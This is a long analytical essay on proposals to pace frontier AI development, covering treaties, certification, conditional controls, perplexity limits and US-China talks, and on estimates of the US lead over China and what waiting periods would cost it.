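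Better algorithms also get more capability from the same computation, so the treaty would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the treaty to check, because a researcher testing a new idea needs far fewer chips than a company training a frontier model, and the work may leave nothing for a satellite or a power meter to detect.

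The coalition would first offer security benefits and access to computing for permitted uses to states outside the treaty. If that failed, it could impose economic sanctions. The United States and China would begin as the only members of the council that governs the agreement, so other states would be accepting rules that those two could change. Scher and colleagues at MIRI expect the coalition to be strong enough to suppress any remaining development that posed a threat. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist and suggest building up to the full treaty in stages.

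### Certification through trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes enforcing AI standards mainly through access to markets. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, rather than companies or individual models, against minimum standards for overseeing AI. Certified states would refuse imports from uncertified countries if the product's supply chain included AI, and could also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs to them. The organisation could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

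One model for the scheme is civil aviation, in which an international body audits national authorities, which supervise their own airlines. Auditors would need to verify that a country had a competent AI regulator that enforced its rules. This would be much less intrusive than inspecting data centres, especially if certified states accepted one another's tests, but it would make some cheating easier. A government could keep good rules on paper while its regulator ignored violations by a favoured developer. Auditors might learn of this only from a whistleblower or after an accident.

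The import ban would be hard to apply to ordinary goods, because customs officers can't see whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. They would have less trouble with AI services, whose sellers are usually known, and with chips, which have few suppliers.

An uncertified state would lose customers and supplies until it met the standard. The harm would depend on which states had joined. If the United States and Europe were members and China was not, China would lose valuable markets, but members would also lose Chinese goods and might hesitate to apply the ban. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a state could join in good faith and keep racing to develop military systems.

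### A national rule that depends on the rival

A legislature could pass a conditional control, specifying in advance when it would tighten or lapse, without an agreement with anyone. Congress might, for example, require developers to wait 14 days before using a new model to build the next one, extend the wait to 60 days once China imposed a similar one, and return to 14 days if China dropped its wait. Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, under which the company would no longer pause without a significant lead, is similarly conditional but binds only Anthropic.

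If the rule depends on the size of the lead, officials must estimate how capable the rival's best model is. They can test the models the rival has released, but not those it uses only internally. If the rule depends on the rival's conduct, they must find out whether its laboratories are really waiting, and a published Chinese regulation would not prove that they were.

A government would probably need its intelligence agencies for either purpose. Fist and colleagues recommend that American agencies learn to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation, much as they track fissile material to help international nuclear inspectors. The agencies would look for large undeclared data centres and for signs that foreign companies were ignoring their commitments on risk. But much of this evidence would be secret and incomplete. American developers who wanted the control to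 lapse could claim that China was cheating, and the public would be unable to check.

The two conditions also give China different incentives. If American rules tighten when China's do, China gains something from restraint, because its restraint also slows the United States. If American rules lapse when China gets close, China gains nothing by holding back, and the control disappears late in the race, when the models are most dangerous.

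Under such a rule, the only penalty for a state that refuses to reciprocate is that its competitor resumes development at full speed. This is a weak deterrent if the state expects to win an open race. Slow detection would weaken the deterrent further, much as it undermines mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms.

### Pretraining progress as a measure of pace

On 22 November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare how well their models predict text after pretraining and agree on common limits based on this and other measurements. Unlike a limit on computation, this measure takes account of better algorithms.

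A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over N tokens of text that the model did not see in training is its log-perplexity, L:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. The figures below are for OpenAI's main test set, which comes from its own code. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

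| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capabilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

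Pachocki wants developers to stop at an agreed level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to current monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He did not give a figure for the first limit.

Developers may not have long to agree on one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in five or six months at the later rate, compared with roughly three years at the earlier one. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. In *OpenAI Shares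 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but accepts that the small test set makes it possible.

Perplexity doesn't capture what developers add after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have permitted most of that progress. OpenAI lists this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that train and test on different data. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes still prefers perplexity to computation alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computation more efficiently. A limit would probably also need at least one measure of finished models.

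To enforce a perplexity limit, an inspector would have to test the model as it stood after pretraining on secret text, because a developer that knew the text could train on it and distort the score. The inspector would also need to know that the developer had no better model elsewhere. Outsiders could test a Chinese open-weight model without permission if its developer had published the pretrained version, but they could not test a model kept inside the company. For now nobody can compare even the American companies. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no such pretraining figures from other laboratories and questioned whether rivals would accept a shared cap.

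### Support among developers

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies urged governments to pace frontier development, even though a limit would slow their own work. The letter shows that support extends beyond the chief executives who backed pacing in September. However, employees don't set their companies' strategy, and American employees can't speak for Chinese laboratories.

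Fist and colleagues examined the letter's claims for the Institute for Progress and agreed with some of them. They think the evidence points to rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much such automation would speed up capability gains or whether it would pose severe risks. They recommend preparing for a slowdown without committing to one. One of their reasons is that if AI causes serious disruption before governments are ready, the backlash could produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

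Fist and colleagues also warn that an agreement with China would give both countries a strong incentive to cheat. No technology for verifying AI agreements is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people work on verification. The candidates include chips that securely report what code they run, spot checks on computations, and power meters whose readings indicate the type of work being done. Without better tools, they write, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing", presumably because a complete stop is easier to check than a limit on particular kinds of research.

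They propose testing the tools in a contest. Teams would run real AI workloads on small clusters, sign mock agreements about how to use the clusters, and win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. This seems a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it would not test whether inspectors can find hidden sites. According to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time of writing, on Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand. An inspector who counted only the chips inside China would have missed that training run.

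### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the next round would be in November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

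In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such exchanges could prepare for a later agreement, since both governments have to accept the same test before either can rely on its result. The exchanges would not oblige anyone to delay a model that performs badly in testing.

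The incident channel was still mostly undefined a week later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. If each government can decide which incidents to report, the channel will help in an emergency that both want to contain but will be of little use for detecting a breach that one of them wants to hide.

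When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked for better communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that Trump, in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit there, called AI almost entirely positive but in need of care, and repeated his opposition to "globalist" regulation. Euronews' headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), presents the two leaders as opposed.

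That contrast became less sharp the next day, when Trump announced the "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that he gave no date for negotiating them. He may accept a limit agreed by two governments even though he does not accept a global regulator, which would fit MIRI's council of two better than a new organisation for certifying states.

Bessent insisted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the leaders' agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions has nothing to do with competition. Such a promise would barely slow model development, which may be why it came first. None of the commitments announced so far would slow a laboratory in either country.

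### China's diplomacy and its own best models

China has made several international proposals on AI, including the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan for building AI capacity in developing countries in 2024 and the Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing gains from these proposals even if they do little for safety. In their view, China wins goodwill in developing countries, and if its rules spread abroad, Chinese companies can export their models more easily while American companies face higher costs.

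They also warn that Chinese officials mean something different by "safety". So far, they write, China has treated model safety primarily as a matter of protecting the regime. For example, a safety benchmark from a think tank under the industry ministry has a category for politically sensitive subjects such as territorial claims and historical issues. An agreement to test models for safety could therefore mean quite different things in the two countries unless it named the capabilities to test, such as the ability to break into computer systems.

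This is a reason to doubt that China's proposals show a willingness to slow down, but the proposals may still be useful. After asking for international rules for years, Beijing would find it awkward to refuse a specific one in public. Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in these talks and shape the rules, whatever Beijing's motives.

Beijing may also restrict its own companies. An essay in The American Conservative, written soon after Washington lifted the June order, refers to reports from mid-2026 that China was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models. The essay doesn't identify the reports or name any Chinese official, and it adds "if true", so the claim remains tentative until a Chinese ministry publishes a rule.

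Such a rule would weaken the argument that only the United States would give up sales for security. But as an access control, it would cut off foreign customers while letting Chinese laboratories keep training at full speed. It could also make a shared limit harder to verify, because outsiders can examine a model with published weights but not one that its government keeps at home.

### Secrets, delay and rival blocs

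Critics worry that inspections would expose secrets, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own treaty. An inspector with physical access to a data centre might learn about a company's algorithms or a government's military work, and the leading state has more to lose than the follower. The usual answer is to build instruments that reveal only what the agreement requires, such as whether the chips are running existing models or training a new one. Fist and colleagues think such privacy-preserving checks are possible but not ready. Until they are, satellite images and infrared sensors can help locate large data centres, though they reveal much less about the work inside.

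A ban on large training runs would also limit the damage from a leak, because a state that obeyed the ban could not use a stolen method at full scale. This protection would end if the treaty collapsed, since the follower would keep what it had learned.

Another objection is that a state might negotiate to buy time. China could prolong the talks while its laboratories caught up, particularly if Washington loosened chip controls or delayed its own models to keep them going. But Washington can negotiate without making either concession. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the November chip rule, to which China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times.

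Chinese officials may have the opposite suspicion, that Washington wants an agreement to preserve its lead. MIRI's draft treaty partly addresses this concern by holding everyone to the same low limit on training, and MIRI admits that the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That could make it more attractive to Beijing, but it also makes the United States less likely to agree.

A small group of complying states could also become a bloc. States left outside would have more reason to develop their own chips, models and standards, and would be harder to bring in later. The November declaration on supply chains by the United States and nine partners, which is partly meant to stop sensitive technology from reaching others, shows how easily this could happen. Supporters of certification can answer that any state may join once it meets the standard. Wong and Fedasiuk give another reason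 to act: cheap open-weight models may entrench Chinese standards abroad if Washington stays out of the talks.

The open membership argument is convincing only if China could meet the standard without changing its political system or its alliances. It might be able to accept rules on testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents. If certification also depended on free expression or cooperation with American export controls, China would almost certainly stay out, and the members would still compete with the rival that worried them most.

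## How large the US lead is, and whether controls would use it up

Without an agreement that binds China, slowing US laboratories would use up some of the United States' lead. Most estimates of that lead fall between four months and a year. A control that delayed the laboratories by nine months could therefore use up all of it, though a delay of a few weeks would use very little.

### What the estimates compare

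Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines a model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch measures the gap on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score and finding how long ago the best American model was last at or below it. Scores within one point count as equal. 80,000 Hours also compares test scores between the two countries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, and Amodei's second essay give rougher figures.

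| Source | What it compares | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best released Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, from any country | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models on dozens of tests | Late 2026 | About 6½ months |
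| Anthropic | Leading Chinese and American models | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Amodei, in Freedom Bunker | Chinese and American laboratories | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

David Sacks, who opposes the kind of rules Amodei wants, has put the lead at six to nine months. The two men roughly agree on its size but disagree about what the country can safely do with it. Amodei's 12 months is an upper limit, so a plan that counts on all of it would be optimistic even by his own account. Neither he nor Anthropic is a disinterested judge, since the company wants tighter controls on China.

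The gap between the two countries has varied a good deal around Epoch AI's average. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

The more recent four-month figure compares open models with closed ones. It reasonably approximates the gap between the countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models in Epoch AI's earlier comparison were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. However, Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have begun keeping their best models to themselves. If so, comparisons based on open models will overstate how far China is behind.

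The scores are also imprecise. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first American model clearly above that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so Kimi is five months behind by this measure. But Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi's true score. At the bottom of that range, Kimi would be more than eight months behind, and at the top it would be level with the best American models of the same month. This calculation, which is the author's own, somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because the ranges for American models are skewed in the same direction and the errors are probably correlated.

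The choice of tests matters about as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. Presumably some developers tune their models to the public questions. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, although both American models were only weeks old. An independent index ranked K3 third, behind those two models. K3 was strong by either measure, but results on tests chosen by the developer are poor evidence that China has caught up.

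Government testers could in principle give a better answer, because they can keep their tests secret. The UK AI Security Institute's reported figure is 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, which matches the general estimates but covers only one field. The best-known result from the Commerce Department's CAISI compares safeguards and can't be converted into months of capability. It found that a DeepSeek model from May 2025 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't see its latest results.

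Seven months or so seems the best working figure for the US lead in late 2026. It applies to released models. Laboratories in both countries have stronger unreleased models, and nobody outside knows how those compare.

### Why sixteen times the computing power is not years of progress

80,000 Hours reports both the lead of six and a half months and an American advantage in computing power of roughly 16 to 1. The two figures are compatible because each further step in capability takes several times more computation than the last, so even a large advantage in computing power amounts to only a few steps.

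Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage would be worth about 14 to 29 months. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American laboratories, which is close to the bottom of that range. The actual lag is about half as long, so on these figures, learning from American laboratories saves China roughly seven months.

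Two other things weaken the link between how many more chips the US has and how many months ahead its models are. American companies use part of their computing power to serve customers, and they have far more customers than Chinese ones do. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. Developers also trained the models on sale today with the chips they had at the time, so a widening gap in computing power takes time to show in test scores.

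Anthropic argues that a computing advantage compounds, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find methods that get more out of each chip. If that is right, today's ratio of US to rival computing power is a better guide to the lead in two years than to the lead now. But the rival can use these methods too once it learns of them, which reduces the benefit to the leader.

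The same arithmetic can be used to estimate what the United States would lose if it limited its laboratories' computing power. ChinaTalk expects that the laboratories could give up a large share and lose less ground than most people would guess. Giving up half would set them back roughly four to seven months, by Alexander's conversion. That is less than half of the lead implied by the computing advantage, but most or all of the lead measured in tests.

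### The case that safety rules cost too little to lose the race

Alexander, writing in November 2025, thinks it is a mistake to worry that the safety laws legislators were then seriously considering would make the US lose to China. Those laws required the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

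He estimated the cost of such testing from the budgets of two organisations that already did it, METR (about $5 million a year) and Apollo Research (about $15 million). Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he put the figure at $25 million. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion to $75 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would add at most 0.1 per cent. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He added another 1 per cent for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be demanded next.

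A 2 per cent increase in the cost of training would reduce a tenfold American advantage to about 9.8-fold. That is a loss of three to six days of lead, by Alexander's conversion. Even if he underestimated the cost of these rules by a factor of ten, they would set the United States back by only a month or two.

This convincingly answers the claim that any regulation would let China win the AI race. It doesn't cover the controls now in dispute, because a rule that makes a laboratory wait uses up time, whatever its financial cost. Alexander also considered a complete pause, but noted that most people who want one want China to pause too.

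He also names rules that could do real harm. He divides the race into computing power, models and applications, and expects China to be strongest in applications, since it already leads in most advanced manufacturing and its government can override objections. He describes China's strategy as staying one or two years behind in models while building them into factories, robots and weapons faster than the United States does. For this reason, he worries about Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. The burden falls on thousands of small users, some of whom may give up on AI.

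By the same reasoning, an access control may set a country back more than a testing requirement does. The June order, for example, cut off American businesses that were using the models. A country that used such orders often would slow its own progress in the part of the race where Alexander thinks it is weakest.

### Talent, electricity and data

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI governance institute GovAI, thinks people keep expecting China to overtake the US, even though tests keep finding it behind, because they count resources that do little for frontier models. She also finds the popular evidence on each of these resources poor.

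Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, although some well-known researchers have returned to China, including the heads of AI at Moonshot and Tencent. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth of American salaries and have too few chips for researchers to try out new ideas freely. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

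Qian's figure follows people who had already moved to the United States, so it misses those who never leave China. 80,000 Hours writes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China and that a growing number stay there to work. This could matter a great deal over a decade. Qian replies that it would not change much during a slowdown, and she is probably right if the delay lasts only months.

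China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and AI uses a lot of it. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. Neither point seems decisive, since a government can direct power to data centres. Her better argument is that electricity helps AI only if there are chips to use it, and China is short of advanced chips and memory. Cheap power does let China run less efficient chips, so electricity would matter more if Chinese factories began to make such chips in very large numbers.

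American and Chinese laboratories train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Qian points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, and that Chinese companies have little reason to share the data their own platforms hold. This weakens the argument that China's surveillance and closed internet platforms give it data nobody else has. Recent gains have also come increasingly from post-training, which needs specialised exercises and examples. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. China's industry for producing post-training data is at an early stage, and its laboratories still buy some of what they use.

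Qian concludes that the fear of China is more psychological than technical, because people mistake a government plan for an achievement, or a few examples for the whole country. That explains why the fear has persisted despite so many test results, but a government could also reasonably worry about a lead that it can measure only to within several months.

When Qian visited Washington, several people told her that the United States needed to be further ahead before it could be comfortable with slowing down. She asked them "How far ahead is far ahead?" and nobody had a clear answer. The policies seemed to her to imply that a larger lead is always better. If no lead is ever large enough, the demand to get ahead first can postpone regulation permanently.

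Whether the US lead is long enough depends on what the time is for. Amodei asked for an extra year or two, which is more than the present lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so no realistic lead would be long enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If that failed, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The present lead may be enough for less ambitious controls, and we can roughly estimate how much of it one of them would use.

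### What a 60 to 90 day wait would cost

Suppose an American laboratory trains three new frontier models a year and has to wait 60 to 90 days after training each one before using it to develop the next. If all progress stopped during the wait, the laboratory would lose 180 to 270 days a year. The calculations in this example are the author's own.

Progress would not stop, because researchers could carry on with the previous model. Let g be the number of times faster the laboratory's research goes with the new model than with the old one. During a wait of W days, the researchers do as much work as they would have done in W/g days with the new model. With n waits a year, the annual loss is

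n × W × (1 − 1/g).

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, g is 1.2, and each 60-day wait sets a laboratory back 10 days. The final column below shows how long a seven-month lead would last if every leading American laboratory lost the same amount of time and China did not slow down.

| Research speed with the new model | Annual loss, 60-day waits | Annual loss, 90-day waits | How long the lead lasts |
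|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 30 days | 45 days | About 5 to 7 years |
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 135 days | About 1½ to 2½ years |
| So fast that work with the old model hardly counts | 180 days | 270 days | About 9 to 14 months |

Controls could use up less of the US lead than the table suggests. While it waits, a laboratory can test the new model, prepare data and build data centres, and some of that work would have held up the next model anyway. Amodei's proposal exempts safety work, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* says the wait would apply only to a much more capable model, so minor releases would not trigger it. Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run but continued smaller-scale research, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei expects this research to make up some of the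 lost time but by no means all of it.

The time lost grows as AI takes over more of the research. When people have most of the ideas and the model helps them write code, the old model is nearly as good and g stays close to 1. Once models choose and run the experiments, a better model may speed up everything, and the loss approaches the full length of the wait. Freedom Bunker notes that Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. But g could still be small, since writing code is only part of research and last year's model could write much of it too. No developer publishes a figure for g, although each could probably estimate its own.

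The formula also leaves out knock-on effects. Delaying one model also delays its use in developing the next, which is one reason a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in Gould and Bostock's simulation. An agency could also extend the wait. If laboratories started producing much more capable models every 49 days, the recent median gap between releases, 60-day waits would overlap and researchers would never work with the newest model.

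A 30-day review before release would barely reduce the American lead on this measure, because developers can use the model for research in the meantime. It would still make the lead look smaller, because Epoch AI counts from the date of release. If American laboratories began holding every model back for 30 days, a seven-month gap would at first appear as six, even though the laboratories were as far apart as before.

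### Whether China would slow down too

The table assumes that China keeps its pace whatever the United States does. ChinaTalk considers that unlikely because Chinese laboratories benefit from following American ones, much as a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. They can distil American models, copy proven methods, and buy the same training exercises and specialised datasets as American laboratories, later and more cheaply. Anthropic adds that Chinese researchers use American models to help with their own work.

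The effect on the US lead depends on the control. ChinaTalk expects a release delay to leave the real gap about the same or widen it. If learning from American models saves China about six months, and American laboratories hold their models back for six more months, the material Chinese laboratories learn from will be about six months older. Limits on the computing power or AI assistance that American laboratories may use would reduce their lead, but ChinaTalk does not expect them to lose it altogether. It concludes that the United States could regulate alone.

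The argument for release delays is strongest for distillation, which requires access to the model. It is weaker for published methods, which researchers can describe before the model that uses them comes out. It is weakest for theft, because a spy who copies the weights of an unreleased model gets a better model than any customer has, and a longer delay gives the spy more time. Longer delays therefore require better security. According to UA.News, Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal weaknesses and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

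Slowing AI development in the United States would also leave China's supply of American chips unchanged. Anthropic's May paper cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, and a criminal case over $2.5 billion of servers allegedly diverted to China. Laboratories with those chips can keep experimenting whatever American developers release, unless the US government separately cuts off the chips.

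If American progress stopped tomorrow, Chinese laboratories would still have about seven months of American work left to learn from, and would slow down only as they ran out of things to copy.

There is limited evidence that Chinese AI progress depends on American progress. Chinese models have stayed 4 to 14 months behind American ones for three years, which could mean that American progress helps them advance or that the two countries are advancing independently at similar speeds. *America First*, a post on the blog mtslive, argues that slowing American capabilities would probably slow open models elsewhere, but this relies on one researcher's rough estimate of what makes those models good, and it is unclear how confident he is in it. Nobody has yet seen what Chinese laboratories do when American ones slow down for more than a few weeks. An American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat,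 but it seems unwise to plan on China slowing by the same amount.

### If a few months were decisive

The strongest reply to these calculations is that recursive self-improvement may soon make a month's lead matter far more than it does today. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an older essay from Situational Awareness, predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons.

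On Epoch AI's index, a four-month gap between open and closed models equaled about 8 points in early 2026. If progress ran four times as fast, four months would equal about 32 points, the whole distance from GPT-4 in 2023 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. A follower still four months behind would then have a far inferior model. This is also the author's own calculation, and the fourfold speed is only an assumption.

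Others besides Amodei think this process has begun. Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that his company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged Anthropic's June report on the subject arguably more important than the export order that followed a week later. According to Alexander, Chinese leaders mostly do not believe in recursive self-improvement, or they would not be so relaxed about being a year or two behind in models. If he is right and the process is real, the American lead matters more than they think.

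The reply weakens the reassuring side of the argument more than the alarming one. Alexander's three to six days would still be a small loss even if progress were several times faster. But a Chinese laboratory whose own models did most of its research would have less need to copy American models, so it might not slow down when American laboratories did. Its shortage of chips would still hold it back, perhaps severely, because automated researchers need computing power both for themselves and for their experiments.

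The effect of the waiting period would change most. While people still do most of the research, a 60-day wait might delay a laboratory by ten days. Once models do most of it, the same wait could delay the laboratory by nearly the full 60 days. Each of those days would also matter more to the race, because progress would be faster. The wait would therefore set the United States back most at the stage for which Amodei designed it.

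## Whether rivals and other suppliers fill the gap

A control can drive customers away from a country's laboratories without reducing the laboratories' lead. Critics of the June order expected it to send users to Chinese suppliers. It could also have led other governments to fund their own AI systems, or researchers to leave American laboratories, though both take much longer than switching models. American companies used Chinese models far more in 2026, but the rise began months before the order, and the companies that explained their choice usually cited price.

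### GLM-5.2 as a substitute

Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. By 15 June, the summary of Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026) described Zhipu as filling the gap. The model's programming interface opened a day later, according to the date on *Z.ai* (2026), a page on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many companies' models. Zhipu must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order may have drawn attention to the model but did not lead Zhipu to build it.

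GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model of its day. It scored 51 on an independent index, where the next open models scored 44, and ranked second to Fable 5 at building web pages, according to Simon Willison, a software developer. It was further behind on office work. In a test where AI agents write spreadsheets, presentations and memos, Fable 5 scored 1,587, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. These are Elo ratings, as in chess. On the usual scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work to GLM-5.2's about 86 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.8's work to GLM-5.2's about 63 per cent of the time, by the author's calculation.

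Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale during the shutdown, was a better replacement for Fable 5 in office work than GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 was cheaper. On one test of AI agents, GLM-5.2 scored within a percentage point of Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the cost, according to 许 in *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*.

### How much American companies switched

OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. The first two rows below come from Quartz (2026), the third from Fortune (2026) and the last from Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*.

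| Period | Users | Chinese models' share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | US companies | 4.5% |
| Each week from 8 February to early July 2026 | US companies | Above 30%, with a peak of 46% |
| Mid-July 2026 | US companies | 58% |
| July 2026 | All users | Nearly two-thirds |

Among all users, Chinese models overtook American ones around 19 March, nearly three months before the order, and stayed ahead. Among American companies, however, their share rose again after the order. Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* gives 63 per cent for the first week of July, which is hard to reconcile with the 46 per cent peak unless the two figures count different things. The timing of the rise is consistent with an effect of the shutdown, but also with the arrival of GLM-5.2, and in mid-July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the share was still well above its earlier peak.

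aicentral, in *The Undercut*, a newsletter, claims that American companies' use of Chinese models surged during the shutdown, but gives no figures for those weeks. OpenRouter's daily data are public, so anyone could check. There was little use of Fable 5 to redirect, because it had been on sale for only three days. The most-used models that NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax* lists for the week to 15 June include three older Claude models but not Fable 5.

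OpenRouter's figures also exaggerate how much of the market has switched, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Journal du Net warns that the marketplace is far from representative. Its token counts are also a poor measure of spending, since Chinese open models cost 60 to 90 per cent less than the leading American ones. If all the American tokens had been sold at the leading models' prices, the Chinese models' 58 per cent share of tokens would be only about 12 to 36 per cent of spending, by the author's calculation.

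Data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, show a much smaller change. Among its customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to a second Fortune article (2026). These figures overstate the use of Chinese models, because the platforms also serve open models from other countries.

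The companies that have explained why they switched to Chinese models cite cost. Lindy, an American start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that Anthropic had been a bigger expense than payroll and that DeepSeek was "just 10x cheaper" (Michigan Public, *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, 2026). Fortune reported in July that Coinbase had halved its AI spending, partly by steering employees to Kimi and GLM. The order could still have influenced companies that haven't given their reasons.

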